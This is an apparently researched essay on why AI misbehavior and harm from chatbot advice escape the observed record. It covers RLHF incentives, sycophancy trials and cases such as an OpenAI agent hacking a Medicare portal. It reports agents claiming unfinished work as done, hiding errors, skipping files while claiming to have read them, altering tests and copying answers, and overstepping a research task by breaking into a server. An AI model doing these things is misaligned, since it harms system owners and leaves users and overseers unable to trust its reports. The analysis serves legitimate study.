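*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security-related programming tasks. Of 1,030 usable runs, 170 (about one in six) produced code that passed the functional checks but contained a vulnerability, which a researcher confirmed by hand. The total includes runs that failed visibly, so the share was higher among runs that looked successful.

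In one task, a program built an operating system command from external text, so an attacker could insert commands of their own. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless text and passed. In 52 of the 170 cases, the agent introduced a new vulnerability.

These numbers don't describe current agents. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and the researchers picked some of the tasks to collect more examples of particular failures. They examined by hand only the code their automated security analysis had flagged, so they may have missed vulnerabilities. The limitation of functional tests probably carries over to current agents, because these tests can't detect security flaws they weren't written to look for.

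Four of the systems divide the work among several roles, such as a planner, an engineer and a reviewer, all played by the same language model. In one case, the planner left out the requirement that users be able to read files from only one folder. The engineer followed the incomplete plan. The reviewer checked whether the program had all the requested functions and approved it. At least 87 of the 115 confirmed failures in these systems got past a reviewer. But the collection includes only failures that no reviewer stopped, so it doesn't show how many others the reviewers caught.

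Wu's collection also includes only failures that someone eventually noticed. He examined why his automated checks had missed the first 15 incidents. The checks could not have fully prevented any of them, though they might have given some warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of that kind of problem before. Checks that Wu added afterwards should now stop 13 of the 15 from recurring. His tests were much better at catching known failures than new ones, so passing many tests is little evidence that a system is free of problems nobody has yet encountered.

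Wu began setting aside half an hour a week to read the output, because that had worked better. Reading the output works only if the user remembers what it should look like, and it can't reveal actions that never affect the output.

### The Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

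The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

This was misbehavior even if the agent was only trying to complete its task, because a request for research on medical spending doesn't authorize breaking into a server. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The break-in could easily have stayed hidden, because a person who received only a table of spending figures couldn't tell whether they came from a public page or an internal file.

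The Australian government, which owned the server, didn't notice the break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after a review of past activity that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A person reading day and night, at one minute per run, would need about 1,900 years to read a billion runs, so software must have done most of the searching. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* adds that OpenAI was looking for misaligned activity, meaning behavior that departs from what the developer intends.

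OpenAI notified the government of the break-in on September 10 by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), 84 days passed between the break-in and the notification. OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice and said the government would also investigate why its own systems had failed to detect the agent.

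The case supports the view that developers see more than the people affected, since OpenAI had the logs and found a break-in that the server's owner had missed. But finding it took a deliberate search, almost eight weeks after the break-in, by a company with a security team and software that can sort through billions of runs. A small business that uses an agent may keep the log but have no such team or software.

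The public also learns what a developer finds only if somebody discloses it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier that year. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

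## Advice whose harm appears later

OpenAI could find the agent's break-in at the Medicare portal because it had already happened and the log recorded it. When a chatbot gives poor advice about a diet, an investment or a quarrel, there may be no harm to find yet. The user may thank the chatbot, and the harm may follow months or years later.

Harm from advice can stay out of the observed record for three reasons. It may not have happened yet when the user judges the advice. It may have happened without the user connecting it to the advice. Or nobody may know what would have happened without the advice, and so whether the advice did any harm.

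An invented example about money involves all of them. A 35-year-old woman asks a chatbot for the cheapest fund that tracks the world's stock markets, and puts $10,000 into the one it names. That fund charges 1 percent a year, while a nearly identical one charges 0.1 percent. If stocks return 6 percent a year before fees, she will have about $43,200 after 30 years, compared with $55,800 in the cheaper fund. The wrong answer costs her $12,600, with only $90 lost in the first year and more than half in the last ten. By then she may not remember who recommended the fund. Her statements also show a gain, so she has no reason to look for a loss.

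In this case, she could calculate the difference if she came across the cheaper fund, but nobody could do that if she had asked whether to leave her job and start a business. The results of such advice eventually appear, and a saved conversation can help trace them to the advice, but nobody can observe what would have happened if she had ignored it.

### Three months of sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. His physical examination was normal, but a blood test showed a chloride level of 126 millimoles per liter, well above the normal range of 98 to 108. The doctors admitted him to monitor and correct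 his blood salts.

The chloride reading didn't fit the other results. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* explains that when chloride, a negative ion, builds up, the body normally compensates by getting rid of bicarbonate, which is also negative. This man's bicarbonate was high too, at 36, while his sodium, the main positive ion, was a normal 141. His anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, was −21, when it is usually positive. The chloride test was more likely reacting to some other substance.

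The doctors consulted poison control specialists. A large dose of aspirin can distort the chloride test, but the man's blood showed no sign of one. That left bromide, which is so chemically similar to chloride that the hospital's test can fail to distinguish them. A bromide test found 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 230 times the top of the reference range. The doctors diagnosed bromism, or bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations.

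Within a day of admission, the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. They gave him fluids and an antipsychotic drug. Once he had improved, he explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice he found was about cutting sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He left the hospital after three weeks and was still well, without medication, two weeks later.

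The doctors never saw the conversation, but they inferred from the timing that the man had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He had read in ChatGPT's answer that bromide can replace chloride, though the doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer came with a note that context mattered, but with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

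So ChatGPT could produce such an answer, but the doctors couldn't establish whether the man had mentioned food or ignored a warning. Bromide may have been a reasonable reply to a bare chemistry question, but it was a dangerous error if he said that he wanted to eat the substitute. Some retellings are more definite than the evidence. Live Science writes that the chatbot suggested the swap, and *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) criticizes a New York Post headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalizing a less dramatic article.

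### Why a common illness might not reach the record

This case was recorded partly because the harm appeared within months, a laboratory could identify the poison, and the man recovered well enough to tell his doctors where he had got the idea. Bromism is also rare enough today for a medical journal to publish a single case. A single case would have been unremarkable in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide and bromism may have contributed to as many as 8 percent of psychiatric admissions.

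Suppose 100,000 people follow a chatbot's advice about diet, and it raises their risk of a heart attack from 1.0 to 1.1 percent a year. Over a year, about 1,100 of them have a heart attack, and about 1,000 of those would have had one anyway. No test can identify the other 100. A cardiologist has little reason to ask about chatbots, and a patient who did blame one would have about a 1 in 11 chance of being right. The 100 heart attacks caused by the advice are far more harm than one case of bromism, but the record may contain none of them.

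Mental illness can be hard to attribute to a chatbot even when the person is known to have used one. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report a case of psychosis that began in the context of chatbot use. They note that it remains unclear how many of the cases in the media are new illnesses and how many are existing ones that got worse. A full transcript would show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the person would have become ill without it.

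### Personal advice in 1.5 million conversations

Suppose a woman describes an argument with her sister to a chatbot and asks whether she was in the wrong. The chatbot replies that her sister is manipulative and drafts a firm message, which the woman sends. Her sister stops calling. The harm comes quickly, and the woman knows the chatbot wrote the message, but the sisters might have fallen out anyway. If she believes the chatbot, she may think its advice saved her from a bad relationship.

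*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, looked for conversations of this kind among 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest, from none to severe, for "disempowerment potential", which is the potential to lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. When it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that this had happened, such as a user writing that she regretted a message she had sent.

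The ratings in the last two rows of the table come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| | False beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that it happened | 1 in 2,100 | none found | 1 in 5,600 |
| Share of thumbs-up, moderate or severe potential | above average | above average | above average |
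| Share of thumbs-up, signs that it happened | above average | below average | below average |

These cases are rare overall but more common where the advice is personal. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The model's ratings are approximate, because the validation test only showed that more than 95 percent were within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

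Users liked these conversations at the time, whichever kind of potential was involved. The low ratings in the last row partly reflect how the model recognized those cases, which was often by the user's expressions of regret. They are therefore weak evidence that users changed their minds after acting on the advice. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief, and in some cases ended a relationship or lost money over it, still gave more thumbs-up than average. Most of them expressed continued belief, not regret.

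Sharma and colleagues consider their counts of actual harm a lower bound because they examined each conversation in isolation. For example, a user might thank Claude for drafting a message, then send it and lose a friend over the following year. If the user never mentions the loss to Claude, no conversation will record the harm.

Much of this isn't misbehavior. Anthropic, which employs two of the study's researchers, points out in its summary that users actively ask for these answers and usually accept them with little resistance. A model that writes a breakup message on request has done what the user asked. If she sincerely asks whether she was wrong and the model tells her what she wants to hear, it hasn't, but the study's categories don't distinguish between these cases.

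Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Better models may have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so other conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

This approval matters because developers train models on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores candidate answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more common, but it did little to reduce them either.

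### Flattering advice over three weeks

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people discuss conflicts with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model left people less willing to repair the conflict. This may be partly because its answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. People still rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

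The longest experiment on flattery described here lasted three weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because approval could do the most damage in those cases.

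At the end, participants with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their contact with other people at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version, though both groups spent just as much time with others. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, someone from the neutral group would be more satisfied than someone from the sycophantic group about 56 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. A participant who rated her satisfaction 5.5 couldn't know that she would otherwise have rated it 5.7, so the effect is visible only when someone compares the groups.

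People may also choose the version that has this effect. In a separate experiment, 500 participants tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The evidence on conflicts is less consistent. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic version, compared with the neutral one, didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't directly contradict the finding by Cheng and colleagues, since blaming someone is different from being unwilling to make up, but it makes the explanation less certain. In the three-week study, the researchers also instructed the model to flatter, so the results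 don't measure how often people encounter flattery, only its effects. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined with successive generations of its models but hasn't disappeared.

### Feeling better after following advice

A follow-up without a comparison group can be badly misleading, as a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, illustrates. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60 percent said they had followed it.

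When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, participants who had followed it answered about one point more positively, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't. These ratings alone don't show that the advice worked, because people who had followed advice about their hobbies answered similarly, and by the follow-up, average well-being didn't differ between the groups. Perhaps following any advice is good for people, or perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better.

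Apparent harm disappeared in the same way. Around 6 to 8 percent of participants in each group, including those who talked about hobbies, developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold or got noticeably worse. Without the hobbies group for comparison, someone who became depressed after asking a chatbot about her career might reasonably suspect the advice, and news reports about 6 percent of users would sound alarming.

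This is evidence against large, widespread effects on well-being within a few weeks, but it is only weak evidence against rare or slow harm. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would most likely have affected none of the participants. The researchers' software also blocked potentially harmful answers before anyone saw them. Without that software, just under 1 percent of participants would have received at least one such answer.

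### How much delay hides by itself

Even if every harm eventually surfaced and someone always traced it to the advice, the record would be incomplete while use is growing, because much of the advice would be too recent for its harm to have appeared.

Call the number of harms that have surfaced *S* and the number still to come from advice already given *P*. If pending harms surface at a constant rate *λ*, the record gains *λP* harms a year. If use has grown at a constant rate *g* for a long time, and the advice is as harmful as ever, then *S* and *P* both grow at that rate too. The record must therefore gain *gS* harms a year. These are two expressions for the same number:

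*gS = λP*

The share of harms that have surfaced so far is therefore

*S / (S + P) = λ / (λ + g)*

If the mean delay is two years, *λ* is 0.5 per year. If use doubles every year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The share is then 0.5 / 1.19, or about 42 percent. The table shows the share for other delays and for slower growth.

| Mean delay | Use grows 20% a year | Use doubles every year |
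|---|---|---|
| Three months | 96% | 85% |
| Two years | 73% | 42% |
| Ten years | 35% | 13% |

If 42 percent of the harm from past advice has appeared so far, the number of recorded harms would grow to 2.4 times its present level even after everyone stopped asking chatbots for advice. Reports could therefore keep rising for years after developers had fixed the problem.

The delay is also hard to estimate from the record, because quick harms surface first. In the example with a two-year mean, the harms recorded so far would have taken about ten months to appear on average (1 / (*λ* + *g*) years). Anyone who took ten months as the true delay would greatly overestimate how complete the record is.

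The share depends on the assumptions. If every harm took exactly two years to appear, only advice more than two years old could have caused recorded harm, and the share would be 25 percent. If delays varied and use had started from a low level four years ago, the share would be about 39 percent. In practice, users also don't trace every harm to the advice that caused it. If they traced only 2 percent of the harms that surfaced, the record would contain less than 1 percent of the total.

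### Benefits that appear later

The benefits of good advice can also go unnoticed. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to have a mole examined, and a doctor removes it before it becomes cancerous. He will never know that he avoided cancer, and no case report will record it. The formula also applies to benefits. If benefits and harms took equally long to appear and people traced them to the advice equally often, the record would understate both by the same factor, and their ratio would be correct.

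There is no reason to expect the record to miss benefits and harms equally. Users notice some benefits immediately, such as reassurance or an hour saved, and their ratings include these. They rarely notice when advice prevents harm. Incident databases collect only harms, so they can't show whether advice does more harm than good. That is a fair objection to using them as evidence that people should stop asking chatbots for advice, but their count of harms is still incomplete.

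A fair comparison has to look equally hard for benefits and harms. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to get advice either from a chatbot or from whatever they would otherwise have used. They would also need to decide in advance which outcomes to measure, and follow everyone, including people who stop using the chatbot, for long enough to see later effects. Advice may help only by preventing a decline, and a person it helped in this way might notice no change. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomized trial of a well-being app for US college students, tests whether the app improves well-being, protects against a decline, or both.

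Conclusions about a chatbot's advice can depend on what the advice is compared with. The hobby conversations in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues separate the effect of personal advice from the effect of chatting, but someone with a worrying symptom wouldn't normally discuss her hobbies instead. She might ask a friend, a doctor or an internet forum. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked chatbot advice higher overall than the most popular answers on Reddit. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a comparison with crowdsourced human advice in which the models were more sycophantic. Both comparisons assessed the advice itself, not how people fared after following it.

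Detecting small effects on common illnesses would also require very large trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the hypothetical rise in heart attacks from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, researchers would need to follow about 163,000 people in each group for a year. They would need nearly as many to detect a fall of the same size.

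## Whether models behave worse where checking is hard

Unfamiliar subjects, unread logs and delayed harm make misbehavior harder to notice, but they don't by themselves make it more common. Some researchers argue that misbehavior is also more common where checking is hard, because training rewards whatever looks good to the grader. If they are right, the observed record misses a larger share of misbehavior than it would if models behaved equally well everywhere.

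### How training can reward bad work

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that runs tests, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict people's judgments. When the scores come from people, directly or through a reward model, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

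Suppose the task is a report on 40 companies, and the grader has ten minutes to read it. One attempt covers all 40, while another covers only 25 but presents its conclusions as if they applied to all 40. If the grader doesn't count the companies, the two attempts get similar scores, and the incomplete one may score higher because it is shorter and tidier. Training then makes the model more likely to skip companies without mentioning it. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has nothing like a wish to deceive.

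The size of this effect depends on the grader and on how hard the task is. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with automatic checkers, tracks the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The table shows this share for an invented model and two invented graders, both of which accept every correct answer.

| | Grader accepts 20% of wrong answers | Grader accepts 2% of wrong answers |
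|---|---|---|
| Model answers 50% of questions correctly | 17% | 2% |
| Model answers 10% of questions correctly | 64% | 15% |

When the questions are hard and the grader is lax, almost two thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. But the share going to wrong answers is nearly the same for hard questions with the strict grader (15 percent) as for easy questions with the lax one (17 percent). So if models misbehave more in scientific research than in simple programming, poor checking may not be the reason, because research is also harder.

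The grader in training isn't the eventual user, either. A taxpayer can't easily check her return, but a developer can pay analysts to write test returns with known answers, as Column Tax did. So training could reward correct tax answers even though users notice few of the errors. The incentive to look good should be strongest where even the developer has no affordable way to find the right answer, for example in judging whether a research plan is promising.

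### Graders who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF rewards when graders see only part of what a model did. In one example, an agent has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics cards, and the grader sees only the output log. A failed installation normally produces an error message, but the agent can add a short instruction that discards such messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have hidden a failure or never tried the installation.

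This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what training would favor. A successful installation is worth 10 points to the user, and a failure with a visible error is worth −2. A hidden failure is worse, at −5, because the user doesn't know anything is wrong. Not trying is worth 0. The installation succeeds half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the grader thinks there is a 20 percent chance the agent hid a failure, so she scores it 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

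| What the agent does | True average value | Average score from the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and shows errors | 4 | 4 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

Hiding errors is worse for the user but gets the highest score, so training reinforces it. If the grader thought that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hid a failure more than 40 percent of the time, she would score it below a log with a visible error, and training would reinforce showing errors instead.

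Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, in which the model scores higher by making graders overestimate its work. They also describe overjustification, where the model sacrifices some real value to stop graders from underestimating its work. In their example, a different package prints no message when it installs successfully. If the grader tends to suspect that the agent skipped the installation, training favors a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want.

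A short calculation shows why at least one of these must occur. On average,

*judged value − true value = overestimation − underestimation*

If one behavior is truly best, another looks best to graders, and neither is best on both counts, then the one that looks best has a higher judged value and a lower true value. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for that behavior, so graders must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. In the table, graders overestimate the agent's work by 2 points on average when it hides errors, which is the full difference between 4.5 and 2.5.

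Users see the long log that overjustification produces, so complaints would mostly be about overjustification even if training produced both failures equally often.

The theorem doesn't establish how large either failure will be, and real training rarely finds the behavior that scores highest. The theorem also assumes that training doesn't account for what graders can't see. Lang and colleagues tried a version of training that does. In three of four small simulations, it found the truly best behavior when standard training didn't, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. This version requires knowing what graders believe about the parts they can't see, which is hard to establish for real people.

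### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and to argue for its answers. They trained another to solve programming problems from the APPS collection. Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

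After training, evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but the share of answers that were correct barely rose. The table shows the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

| Task and source of the scores in training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
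| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first setup and 18.3 in the third, according to the paper's summary. In a pilot study for the programming setup, people wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the evaluator's first test.

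These results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of them. In the reading task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments for sounding good but not answers for being right. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to determine the answer in more than 86 percent of cases, according to a check with GPT-4o. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

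They then corrected the second of the three setups by giving both models the whole passage, using a newer base model and having it reason before it answered. After these changes, training raised accuracy above 70 percent, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or correct the other two setups. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

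The original team replied that it had limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The paper doesn't mention this choice, and a reward model that never sees the passage has far less information than a hurried reader. The 24.1-point figure is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

The corrected experiment fits the general mechanism, since training improved accuracy once the reward model had access to the evidence. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. But the model being trained had also lost the full passages, so both answering and grading had become harder.

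An additional experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They trained the models on the same tasks but rewarded only correct answers. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Because the tasks were identical, the difference came from the grading. However, the shortened texts probably affected this comparison too. In the reading task, evaluators were also less convinced, partly because training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well.

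### Greenblatt's experience with newer models

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, that leading models have a similar problem in practice. He had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He writes that the models often oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He says they also quite often cheat on very difficult, long-running tasks without making this clear in their reports. He sees these problems mostly on tasks that are large, difficult, or hard to check with a program.

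In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other things while it waited, and to let users interrupt it at certain points. The model wrote a sensible plan that included testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model implemented none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code.

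In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it did only part of that, again without mentioning the rest. A user who relied on the tests and the report would have thought the work was done.

In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines.

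He calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. In his view, it is a collection of habits that scored well in training, mainly because developers do a poor job of grading hard-to-check tasks. He doesn't think it reflects deliberate sabotage or a coherent hidden aim. He infers the role of training from how the models behave and presents no direct evidence from the training itself.

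Greenblatt stresses that his use is unusual. He often gives agents tasks near the limit of their ability and lets them work for a long time without supervision. He expects far fewer of these problems when someone works closely with a model on typical programming tasks. His account is good evidence that the behavior exists, but it doesn't show how common it is for ordinary users. His tasks also tend to be both hard to do and hard to check, so we can't tell from them which difficulty causes the problems.

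He expects rapid improvement on tasks that are as hard for future models, and as hard to check, as his tasks were in April 2026. He sees about a 70 percent chance that within a year the misbehavior on such tasks will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 percent chance that it will almost completely disappear. He thinks similar misbehavior will very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts disagree and checking takes almost as much work as doing the task.

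### Inability or misbehavior

Many of the failures could come from limited ability. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's site asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it. Greenblatt says that in many of his examples it isn't clear which it was. He found that Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, and he attributes this mostly to Opus 4.6's larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. To that extent, the earlier model's failures came from limited context, and a technical improvement reduced them without any change in what training rewarded.

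A small context window can explain why a model leaves work unfinished, but it explains less convincingly why the model reports the work as finished, unless the model has lost track of what it did. When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered no immediately, which suggests that the information was available when it wrote the report.

But the question may also have prompted the model to look at the work again, or hinted that something was missing. Greenblatt mentions that asking the model to look for problems sometimes led it to assume there were some. Researchers could test this by asking the same question about finished work. If a model said no for 90 percent of unfinished tasks and 10 percent of finished ones, its answer would be informative, but if it said no for 80 percent of the finished ones too, researchers would learn very little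 from it.

If models oversell their work because they can't judge it, more capable models should do so less. But if training has taught them to oversell, more capable models may do so more convincingly. Inability probably doesn't explain why the agent failed to mention the script's errors, since the errors were in the output and the agent could identify the failure when Greenblatt asked.

Ability also seems less important in a more recent test of 12 leading coding agents. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked the agents to review collections of code or documents and compared their final reports with their logs. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files it was supposed to review. In about four out of five of these incomplete runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.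 So in roughly half of all runs, the agent gave the user a misleading impression of how much it had read.

These agents can open files, and if a collection was too large for an agent's context window, the agent could still have reported that it hadn't read everything. Runs with such misleading reports also missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that opened every file. The experiment is strong evidence that agents released around or after the time of Greenblatt's essay still misreport their work. It doesn't test whether they do so because checking is hard. That would require a comparison in which the agent did the same review but the user could easily see which files it had opened.

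### Cheating where a program keeps score

Models also misbehave on tasks that a program scores automatically, so a lack of automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. NIST, the US standards agency, cites 2025 findings by METR that models changed the tests or scoring code, obtained existing solutions that the test used to check their work, and exploited other loopholes, often successfully. Another evaluator, Scale AI, found models looking up test answers online. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of these tests, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent.

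Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR tried in 2026 to measure the longest programming task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable and said the model had cheated more than any other public model it had evaluated.

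A scoring program is easy to run but may be easy to fool. A program that checks only the final result can't distinguish a real solution from a copied one. Cheating in such tests fits the view that training teaches models to satisfy the grader. It doesn't support the further claim that models behave worse where checking is hard, because METR found the cheating. Greenblatt's impression is that cheating is much more common on very hard tasks with no clean scoring program, but nobody has comparable counts for both kinds of task.

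Difficulty on its own can increase cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three games, including the word-guessing game Wordle and a sliding-tile puzzle. The researchers planted a hidden solution and a bug in the rules that the models could exploit, so software could tell when a model cheated. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses and the sliding puzzle harder by shuffling the tiles more. For most models and games, cheating became steadily more common as the games got harder, although it was equally easy to detect at every level. Some of the apparent effect of poor checking in Greenblatt's work may therefore be due to difficulty.

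Relying more on a flawed score can also make results worse on the same task. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), software proposed several possible actions for a robot, scored them and chose the one with the highest score. In one group of tasks with a flawed scorer, increasing the number of proposals from 30 to 75 reduced the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 82 to 70 percent and raised safety violations from 10 to 18 percent. With more proposals, the software had more chances to find a bad action that the scorer overrated. The experiment involved no training, and the paper highlights tasks where the effect was strong. But Greenblatt also thinks he sees more cheating when he has agents make several attempts and keeps the best one.

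Grading the same work in two ways can also help. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with researchers' own judgment on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents, from early 2025, often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't use as it was. Some of it lacked adequate tests, and some had poor formatting or general quality.

One would expect this if training mostly rewarded code for passing tests. But a program can easily check formatting, so the agents may have neglected whatever developers hadn't graded, whether or not it was hard to check. The study is small, and most of these shortcomings are poor work rather than misbehavior.

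### What developers report

Developers have published evidence of improvement, some of it on the behavior Greenblatt describes. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, its best-aligned model by a significant margin on essentially everything it could measure. Mythos still took the same kinds of overeager or mistaken actions as earlier models, but less often than any of them, according to *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model). His review of a later system card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, finds that honesty improved considerably, especially when the model worked as an agent.

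If these measurements carry over to ordinary use, they are good evidence that the problem does not simply grow with ability. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Whether the model oversells its work is a separate question, since a report that hides an unfinished task can waste a day of a user's time without threatening a catastrophe.

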